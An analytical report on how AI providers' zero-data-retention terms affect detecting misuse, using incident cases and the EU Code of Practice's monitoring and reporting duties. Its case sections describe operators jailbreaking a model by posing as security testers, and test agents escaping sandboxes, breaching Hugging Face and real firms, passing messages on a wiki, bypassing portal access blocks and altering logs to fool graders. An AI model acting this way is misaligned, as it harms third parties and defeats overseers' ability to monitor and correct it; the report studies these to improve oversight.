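In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group, which targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

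Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It does not say what its detector measured or when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell whether the group worked undetected for days or for months.

Some of Anthropic's evidence would have been available even under ZDR. The company estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several per second. It also noticed that the operators sent in far more data than Claude returned as text, which suggested that the model was sorting stolen files. Both observations need only the number, timing and size of requests and responses. A provider could set alerts on these for ZDR customers too, but an insurer processing thousands of claims a night would produce much the same pattern.

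Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. This work probably depended more on content, because a provider has to identify victims before it can warn them, and the most obvious source for that is the text of the tasks. If the accounts had been under ZDR, Anthropic's terms would still have allowed it to keep the sessions that its classifiers flagged, and those would probably have revealed the attack and some of the targets. It would have lost the innocent-looking sessions before the first flag and unflagged sessions from related accounts, so some victims might never have been warned.

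Even a complete log would not have established what the group stole, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work. A count of thefts based only on the model's outputs would have been too high, so investigators also need evidence from the victims.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the second espionage case. A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 targeted about 50 organisations, including several government agencies. It took students' personal data from an education-technology company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. A lead agent divided the work among many subagents, and the group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions.

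Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* uses this operation to illustrate what older ZDR safeguards can miss because they screen each request separately. The example is plausible but weaker than it looks, because Anthropic does not say what first exposed the group, or that a per-request check missed it. The saved files may even have helped such a check. A session that resumed mid-campaign started with the accumulated context, so a single prompt may have contained both the target list and the stolen credentials. The subagents are harder for such a check to catch, because each may have received only its own small task.

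The stronger evidence for stored records is what Anthropic learned afterwards. It found that teams working on intrusions, malware and foreign-government networks shared tools and infrastructure. It also identified two of the operators as undergraduates and learned that one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Account data might reveal a user's city, but it is unlikely to reveal a job interview. Businesses want ZDR partly because logs detailed enough to identify a spy contain similar facts about every other user.

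A third case in Anthropic's report is the clearest example of an outside tip. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project that follows the Russian mercenary group, pointed Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic reviewed the account and found that its user had produced daily stories for a local radio station, employment contracts that demanded loyalty to Russia, and forged government documents. Most of the stories looked like ordinary local journalism, so a classifier reading them one by one would have had little reason to flag them. Under ZDR, Anthropic could have confirmed that the account existed and was active, but might have had no other way to check the tip. Anthropic also used what it found to build new automated detectors, which required examples.

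### Why vetting customers does not settle the matter

Providers usually approve customers before granting ZDR, so one reply is that spies and propagandists don't get it. Approval is a reasonable basis for thinking they don't sign the contracts, but a less convincing one for thinking they don't send requests under them.

An API key is the secret code that identifies a customer's software to the provider. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month using only keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. His software rotated among the keys so that his traffic mixed with their owners' traffic. In another case, criminals stole a key during one break-in and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

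Anthropic does not say whether any of the stolen keys belonged to ZDR customers. It enables ZDR for an organisation, so a thief using the key of a hospital or bank with ZDR would presumably get the same privacy protection as its employees, even though Anthropic has never checked the thief.

Detection can then fall to the customer, who can see unexpected usage on the bill and compare the requests with its own software's logs. A customer who keeps no such logs can revoke the key but may never learn what the thief did with it.

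### The break-in at Hugging Face

The next two incidents arose in the companies' own tests, where no customer contract limited the logs, so no records were missing because of ZDR. They are useful because the companies kept nearly everything and have described in detail how they used it.

OpenAI uses a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models find and exploit security flaws. It runs the tasks in an environment that is supposed to have no internet access and switches off the classifiers that would block such work for customers. In July 2026, agents in these tests escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the tasks.

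Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Hugging Face then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which drew on its platform logs and on logs from an outside code sandbox that the attacker had used. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it still did not know which model was behind the attack. It considered a jailbroken commercial model and an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, equally possible.

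OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's security software raised an alert about unusual activity on its internal servers, and responders began to shut down the tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, they linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that its own investigation had found the same account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Nine days had passed since the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face.

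Leaked credentials, a server name and a storage account were enough to make this link without the agents' prompts. If the agents had been working for a customer with zero data retention, the same clues would have led Hugging Face to that customer's servers. OpenAI would have learned of the incident only if Hugging Face or the customer had told it.

Stored prompts and outputs were much more important for explaining the attack. OpenAI reviewed millions of runs from past training and testing, including the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they swapped credentials and techniques. The agents mostly turned to the board when they were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible.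 OpenAI also found that probing of the surrounding systems had become more frequent during one of the main model's training runs, partly because it had sometimes been rewarded.

Hugging Face's log could show what the agents did to its servers but none of this, so OpenAI could not have learned from it that the model needed different training and possibly better tasks.

OpenAI also used the old records to test new detectors on an event whose outcome it already knew. It reports that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This figure probably overstates the monitor's performance, since OpenAI had by then studied the incident closely and says that hindsight had improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour. Even so, a provider without stored runs could not have done this test.

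The models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated graders. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. An agent that can write to its own log may remove the evidence, so it matters where records are kept as well as whether they exist.

### Records that nobody acted on

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using an internal software server as a message board and as a route into other systems. The staff on call said it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline and fixed several flaws. The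 cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on warnings. OpenAI had the stored content at each of these points, but it had no rule for deciding when an agent's behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security breach, was serious enough to halt a test. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

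A company that holds the records also decides which outsiders see them. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risks, published an analysis of the incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May, June and early July came before that period, so the public relies on OpenAI's account of them.

### Searching 141,006 test runs

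OpenAI's incident disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review started on 23 July, covered 141,006 runs and had found all three incidents by the following day.

In each incident, Claude was told that it had no internet access and was asked to break into a fictional target. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, had left the connection open. Claude got into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers.

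Detection by the victims could not have replaced the stored records. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published its findings, and neither had noticed anything. The public registry that hosted the malicious package removed it automatically after about an hour, but the removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic. Hugging Face caught its intruder within days, but it may be better than most victims at detecting intrusions.

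The earliest incidents happened in April, at least 85 days before the review found them. Anthropic normally deletes API content within 30 days, so if these had been a customer's unflagged requests under the standard terms, the April records would have been gone by July, just as under ZDR. A 30-day log helps when a clue arrives within a month, but this clue, which came from a problem at another company, took almost three months or more.

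Keeping a random sample of the runs would not have helped much either. The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had kept a random 1% of the runs, it would have had about a 6% chance of keeping any of the six. Random sampling is useful for estimating how often a common problem occurs, but it is a poor way to find a rare one.

As with OpenAI, the text also showed why the incidents happened, and the three models differed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted early that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't, partly because the systems' calendars showed the year 2026. An internal test model stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real. In a network log, the three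 intrusions would have looked similar. Anthropic cautions that three cases are too few to establish that newer models behave better.

Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The evidence had been in storage since April, and the search took two days once somebody knew what to look for. Anthropic says it will expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts.

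These tests differ from customers' use, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often customers' agents do similar things. OpenAI gave its agents far more computing effort on some tasks than its products allow, and neither company ran its usual safeguards. OpenAI says that its production classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, and Anthropic says that its safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. If they are right, per-request checks would have caught these incidents even for ZDR customers. However, these are the companies' assessments of their own products, and neither covers an attacker who is trying to avoid the classifier.

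### The Medicare portal

There is much less evidence about the Australian incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, dates it to 18 June 2026. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public areas of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Australian officials said it read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, but they knew of no access to personal Medicare information. OpenAI notified the Australian government.

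The database's summary doesn't specify which records OpenAI used, or whether the agent was working for a customer or for OpenAI. If it was OpenAI's own research, the company could have kept everything. If it was a customer's task under ZDR, OpenAI would have had account data and perhaps a classifier's signal, and only the customer's and the portal's logs would have contained the full sequence of blocked attempts. The repeated blocks make the agent's behaviour suspicious, and a per-request check would have detected the repetition only if the software had resent the earlier steps.

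### The incidents missing from the sample

These cases can show how records help, but not how often a lack of records does harm. Measuring that would require counting the incidents that ZDR kept hidden, which never become public and so are missing from the list.

A calculation with invented figures shows how little readers can learn from the known cases. Suppose 80 incidents a year happen in traffic with ordinary logs, and the provider discovers half of them. The table compares two possibilities for its ZDR customers.

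| Assumption about ZDR customers | Incidents under ZDR | Chance of discovering each | Discovered | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many incidents, rarely discovered | 20 | 5% | 1 | 19 |
| Few incidents, discovered as often as elsewhere | 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 |

In both cases the provider reports 41 incidents, one of which involved a ZDR customer. Under the first assumption, 19 of the 20 incidents under ZDR stay hidden, nine more than if the provider had discovered half of them, as it does elsewhere. Under the second, ZDR makes no difference. Readers can't tell from the published reports alone which assumption is true. Customers who point out that hardly any known incidents involve ZDR are therefore relying on the same uninformative number as critics who say that concealment would look like this.

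Companies also choose which incidents to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its report are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. Long campaigns probably appear more often than short ones because there is more time to detect them. Anthropic and OpenAI both have commercial reasons to describe their monitoring as effective, and in 2026 Anthropic was also defending a new retention rule and then selling an alternative to it. The published incidents should therefore not be treated as a representative sample, though this is no reason to doubt the individual accounts, several of which are embarrassing to the companies.

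Some incidents come to light without the provider's records. Fortune (2026) reports that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that OpenAI's agents had used a German programming wiki as a private message board for roughly two months. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, and about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September, after a press report, and said that such incidents needed more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The researchers could find the messages because anyone can read a wiki's edit history. Outsiders could not find similar messages on a company's internal file server.

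Victims may well have reported other intrusions that nobody has connected to a particular provider, and these would be missing from the list. The break-in at Hugging Face would have remained an attack by an unidentified model if OpenAI had never made the link.

The share of traffic under ZDR would indicate what share of incidents could go unseen. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident doesn't give it, and neither do Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, its review of the three break-ins or Help Net Security's article about monitoring for ZDR customers. Even a precise figure would be only a rough guide, because approved business customers may cause fewer incidents than the general public. Their incidents may also be more serious, since these customers tend to connect agents to valuable systems.

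The chance of discovering an incident under ZDR is unknown, but a provider could measure it without reading any customer's prompts. With the consent of some ZDR customers, it could have testers run staged attacks through those customers' accounts and count how many its systems noticed. In the illustration, one known incident would imply about 20 in total at a discovery rate of 5%, or about two at 50%. An estimate from one incident would be very rough, but it would at least distinguish a serious problem from a small one.

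## What does the EU Code of Practice expect a provider to monitor and report?

Article 55(1) of the AI Act, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, places four extra duties on providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. They must also track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The article does not mention prompts, outputs or logs.

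*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns the four duties into ten commitments, most of them with several numbered measures. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and signatories can rely on it only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A provider that does not sign must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to their statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

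### What a signatory has to monitor

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to conduct "appropriate" post-market monitoring, mainly to show whether a risk the provider judged acceptable at release may have become unacceptable. The Code covers systemic risks, and its appendix names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore has good reason to look for someone using the insurer's account to write malware, but it doesn't have to look for an employee of the insurer who pads expense claims with a model's help.

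The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a signatory need not collect data that would not help. But under the chapter's first recital (an introductory paragraph that guides how to read the commitments), appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a provider can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. Monitoring that was adequate in 2025 may therefore become inadequate once better methods exist.

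The measure lists eleven example methods. Signatories must take them into account but don't have to adopt them all. They must also keep track of their key decisions on risk and show them to the AI Office on request, so a provider that ignored most of the list would probably have to explain why.

Eight of the eleven methods need no access to customers' traffic:

- collecting feedback from end users
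- offering reporting channels, which may be anonymous
- providing incident reporting forms
- paying rewards to people who find flaws
- setting up community evaluations and public leaderboards
- holding frequent dialogues with affected groups
- watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use
- supporting independent scientific study of the model

These methods work equally well whether or not a customer has ZDR, and they can reveal serious problems. The Nightingale collective, for example, found the OpenAI agents' messages on a public wiki, the kind of source the Code recommends watching. The methods are much less useful for detecting misuse that leaves no public trace, such as GTG-1002's espionage.

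The other three methods concern things the provider is best placed to see. One is collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow, which a provider can partly do with classifier scores and outside reports. Another is monitoring aspects of the model that outsiders can't observe, such as a hidden chain of thought. Under ZDR, a provider can still check the chain of thought while the model produces it, but can't go back to it later the way OpenAI did after the break-in at Hugging Face.

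The remaining example is the only one that mentions logging. It suggests "privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis techniques of the model's inputs and outputs", using watermarks, metadata or other provenance techniques that are at least state of the art. Provenance techniques show where content came from. A watermark, for example, is a hidden pattern in a model's output that lets the provider recognise that output later.

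The wording allows two readings, with very different consequences for ZDR customers. On the first, the provider logs the prompts and outputs themselves and protects them, for instance with encryption and access restrictions. ZDR excludes such logs. On the second, the provider records only metadata about the inputs and outputs, and uses watermarks to recognise the model's outputs when they appear elsewhere. Providers can already do this for ZDR customers.

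The tools in the example support the second reading, since watermarks and metadata help to trace content but are of little use for understanding what somebody asked. The phrase "logging [...] of the model's inputs and outputs" supports the first. Neither reading makes a full log compulsory, because the method is only an example and has to preserve privacy. A provider would therefore find it hard to argue that the Code requires it to read its customers' prompts, but equally hard to argue that keeping a record of them is irrelevant under the Code.

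Signatories that offer or use AI systems containing their own model must also monitor the model as part of those systems. Claude Code is an example, because Anthropic makes both the model and the tool. The requirement doesn't apply to the insurer's claims software, because the insurer built it, but the general duty to monitor the model still does. A ZDR agreement for Claude Code therefore affects monitoring that the Code requires more explicitly than monitoring of the API.

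Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, to those models' chains of thought where available, and to the versions with the fewest safety measures. Models that are at least as safe as a suitable reference model are exempt. The evaluators can test what a model is able to do, but they cannot see what customers are doing with it because they do not get access to anybody's records.

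Signatories use their monitoring results in the Model Report, where they explain to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if an incident, a near miss or a material change in how people use the model undermines that explanation. They must also normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The report must describe how the model has been used, and a provider with many ZDR customers would have to base part of that description on account data and what customers choose to tell it.

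### Looking for serious incidents

Commitment 9 implements the duty to track and report serious incidents. Under Measure 9.1, signatories must consider the eleven monitoring methods for this purpose too. They must also review outside sources, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and help others report incidents by telling users, companies that build on the model and other third parties about any direct reporting channels to the provider or the authorities.

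The two compulsory additions rely on people outside the provider. They would have covered the tip from All Eyes on Wagner, and perhaps a report from Hugging Face if it had known whose model had attacked it. They would probably not have revealed Anthropic's three break-ins, which the company discovered only by searching its stored records, a step Measure 9.1 does not require.

Reports can also reach the AI Office without passing through the provider. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for insiders such as engineers and contractors. A second channel lets a company that has built a system on another company's model complain that the model's provider has broken its duties. The insurer could use this second channel if it suspected its provider of failing to report incidents, but it would first have to notice an incident.

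### Nine items, some of which need content

Measure 9.2 lists what a signatory must track, document and report "to the best of their knowledge". The signatory redacts the report where other EU law requires it. If the signatory lacks some of the information, it must say so in the report. The level of detail should fit the severity of the incident.

The last column of the table is an inference. It assumes the provider has account data and classifier scores but has deleted the prompts and outputs.

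| Item to report | When | Can the provider fill it in without content? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | First report | Usually; the Code accepts best approximations |
| 2. The harm and the victims | First report | Only if the customer, the victim or the press supplies them |
| 3. The chain of events | First report | In outline, with outside help |
| 4. The model involved | First report | Yes, once it knows which account was involved |
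| 5. A description of the available material on the model's involvement | First report | Yes, though there may be little to describe |
| 6. The signatory's response | First report | Yes |
| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | First report | Yes, but only general ones if the cause is unknown |
| 8. A root-cause analysis, with the outputs, the inputs and any safeguards that failed | Final report at the latest | No, unless the customer shares its records |
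| 9. Connected patterns from post-market monitoring, such as data on near misses | Final report at the latest | Partly, from scores and counts |

Suppose a hospital with ZDR uses a model to check prescriptions, the model misses a wrong dose, and a patient dies. The provider can probably complete the first report after talking to the hospital, because it knows which model the hospital used and when, and the hospital can describe what happened to the patient. But the provider can't complete the root-cause analysis without the prompt, because the model may have misread a correct record or the hospital's software may have sent an incomplete one. If the hospital kept no log, or its lawyers refuse to share one, the final report will lack the root cause, which is its most useful part.

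This gap is serious because only the root-cause analysis can show the provider and the AI Office whether other customers are in danger. A faulty record at one hospital affects only that hospital, but if the model regularly misreads doses, the same error could occur at every hospital that uses it.

Signatories report "to the best of their knowledge", so a provider that has deleted the prompts can truthfully report that it doesn't have them. But signatories also commit to having appropriate processes for tracking incidents and to investigating their causes and effects. A regulator could reasonably object that the provider chose not to have the information when it signed a zero-retention contract. Whether that objection succeeds in law depends on more than Measure 9.2.

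### Deadlines that start with awareness

Under Measure 9.3, the time a signatory has for its first report depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights (its learned parameters) out of the provider's control | 5 days |
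| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These seem to be calendar days, since the Code uses the term "business days" elsewhere. A signatory must report even if it only suspects that its model caused the harm, provided that this is reasonably likely. After the first report, it must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The Code allows departures from the first deadline in exceptional circumstances.

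The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, however long ago the incident happened. If the break-in at Hugging Face counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI's five days would have begun on 20 July, when it made the connection, and the report would have been due by 25 July. By then, two weeks had passed since the agents first extracted confidential data. Anthropic found its three incidents by 24 July, so a report would have been due by 29 July, at least 90 days after the earliest of them. Both companies could have met the deadline, and the authorities would still have learned of the incidents weeks or months after they happened.

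The rule is sensible, because providers can't report incidents they don't know about. But it also means that the deadlines don't push providers to find incidents sooner, and a provider that detects fewer incidents has fewer deadlines to meet. Any pressure to detect more has to come from Measure 3.5, where the word "appropriate" leaves room for interpretation.

The Act also covers cyberattacks less clearly than the Code does. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches. An intrusion that exposes personal data may well qualify under the fundamental rights clause, but a provider could dispute whether one that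 exposes only company data qualifies.

Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep the documentation they gather under Commitment 9 for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. This covers the file on an incident, not the ordinary traffic in which the incident might later be found, so it does not preserve the hospital's prompts before anybody knows that a patient has died.

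The five-year rule still affects content that a provider happens to hold. Anthropic would have to keep a flagged session that becomes part of an incident file beyond its usual two-year limit. A provider with a 30-day log would have to copy the relevant part as soon as it suspected an incident. If it learned of an incident on the 25th day, it would have five days before the earliest records were deleted, while its final report might not be due for months.

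### Confidentiality and lost evidence

Two of the chapter's recitals are in tension. Recital (d) preserves confidentiality obligations, including commercial ones, to the extent that EU law requires. Recital (j) says that information about what could have led to a serious incident is often dispersed and may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the provider learns of the incident. It uses this to justify processes that document relevant information in advance, since signatories can't start collecting it afterwards.

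Recital (j) accurately describes the problem with ZDR, though it was written about incident reporting in general. But it calls for "relevant information", which need not mean every prompt, and it does not specify who should hold that information.

EU law protects personal data and trade secrets, and the AI Act leaves the EU's data-protection rules in place. A ZDR contract may promise more than these laws demand, for example that the provider will delete prompts containing neither personal data nor secrets, and recital (d) does not clearly protect that extra promise. Where the text is unclear, under recital (i), signatories should interpret the commitments in light of their objective, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. That favours recital (j), though recitals only guide interpretation, and no measure in the chapter directs a provider to store customers' content.

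Customers may also worry that their prompts will reach the AI Office in an incident report. Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, request only strictly necessary data, and delete it when they no longer need it. This reduces the risk of a leak from the AI Office, but it doesn't help a hospital or bank whose obligations forbid it to let the provider keep the data at all.

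### The Act after the July 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act shortly before enforcement began. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 was published on 24 July, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and came into force three days later. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses in sensitive areas, by 12 or 16 months. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, the regulation rolled back nothing already in force. The four duties in Article 55(1) remain in the amended text set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

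Article 75a gives the AI Office a new power to order certain companies to retain all the data and documents it needs to assess their compliance. The power covers AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. It would probably cover Claude Code, but not the insurer's software unless the insurer had also developed the model. The order preserves evidence for a case, so it can stop a company from deleting records but can't recover those already deleted.

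The Commission has been able to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can request documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and ask a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it sets a fine, the Commission must take into account the commitments a provider has made under a code of practice. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

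The AI Office used its power to request information within the first month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The other covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models once they are on the market.

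The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's three incidents. The AI Office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". The August requests covered nearly the same subjects, so she was probably describing those.

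The requests show that the AI Office regards monitoring of use as part of what it enforces. They don't show what monitoring it considers adequate, or whether it has asked about customers with ZDR. Article 91 obliges a provider to supply the requested information, and the Commission can fine it for incomplete or misleading replies. The Commission could use such a request to obtain the share of traffic under ZDR, which the companies' incident reports leave out.

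The Commission also plans to set up secure environments where it could test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. These tests would help it assess what models can do but would not show how customers use them.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that OpenAI may have reported voluntarily. One argument for this view is that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market. The opposing argument is that Article 55(1) expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, and that signatories of the Code commit to tracking incidents over the model's entire lifecycle. The dispute matters less for ZDR, because business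 customers use models that are already on the market.

### State laws in the United States

California and New York also require developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, to report safety incidents, but neither state requires them to read or store customers' prompts. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline. A provider that had been told about an incident could complete California's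 report without seeing any customer content. The EU Code also requires an account of the inputs and outputs that led to the harm.

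## Why did Anthropic require 30-day retention in 2026, and why did it change course?

EU and state rules largely let providers decide whether to store prompts. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended ZDR for its most capable models. Twelve weeks later, it began to restore ZDR for some customers.

### What the rule changed

Anthropic introduced the rule along with two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and offered Mythos 5 only to approved partners. It placed both in a new category, which its *Covered Models* defines as models that are a substantial step up from earlier ones and create "elevated risk if misused". The rule required every platform that sold these models to retain prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, and Anthropic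 could add future models to the category.

Most customers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored their content. The rule affected organisations that had ZDR. They could keep using older Claude models on their existing terms or turn retention on in a workspace, a section of a customer's account with its own settings. Anthropic did not offer ZDR in any workspace with access to a covered model. A bank that enabled Fable 5 for its programmers therefore seems to have lost ZDR for the older models in the same workspace. Customers with ZDR on Microsoft Foundry had to open a separate Azure subscription.

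### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that some attacks become visible only over many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation had a 1% chance of success, 300 of them would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. This is a weak example, because a provider can count an account's refused requests without keeping the text. The other examples, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, support the rule better, because the classifier may refuse nothing in such a campaign, leaving the provider no refusals to count.

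In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gave stolen credentials as another reason for retention. Some of the misuse Anthropic had seen involved credentials taken from its business customers, and it says this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. Under ZDR, a provider can catch a careless thief by noticing a jump in volume or requests at odd hours, but it is more likely to need the content if the thief hides in the owner's normal traffic, as the activist who rotated stolen keys did.

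Anthropic's August 2026 risk report may contain the best evidence for keeping records, though it concerns Anthropic's contractors, not its customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people used these platforms, where contractors rate and test models, and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging of suspicious traffic, so nobody received a warning.

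Anthropic could still check for misuse because it had the raw transcripts. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything people had typed during those eleven months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make the model misbehave, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the exercise transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Under ZDR, per-request checks are the main protection, and after a failure like this one the provider would have no transcripts to search.

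None of this explains why the period is 30 days. As Help Net Security notes, Anthropic argues only that it needs to keep data for "a meaningful period of time". Anthropic already applied a 30-day period to ordinary business customers, so it may have extended its usual terms to those with ZDR.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, did not require the rule either. According to the security blog rud.is (2026), offensive hacking is not one of the policy's four threat models, yet it influenced more of the August risk report, including the decision on retention, than anything else did. Anthropic could therefore relax the rule later without missing a formal safety threshold.

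### Who could read the stored prompts

Anthropic tried to make retention acceptable by limiting human access, but it soon loosened the wording of those limits. The table compares the first published version of Anthropic's help page, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, with the July and October versions.

| | 9 June | July and October |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic staff can read content | If flagged for potential serious harm, or at the customer's written request | Through a controlled access path, "for example" if automated systems flag potential harm |
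| Limits on reviewers | A small approved group, using tools that prevent export, copying and downloading | A small approved group |
| What Anthropic keeps beyond 30 days | Content in a safety investigation, or that the law requires it to keep | Content that automated systems have flagged, or that the law requires it to keep |

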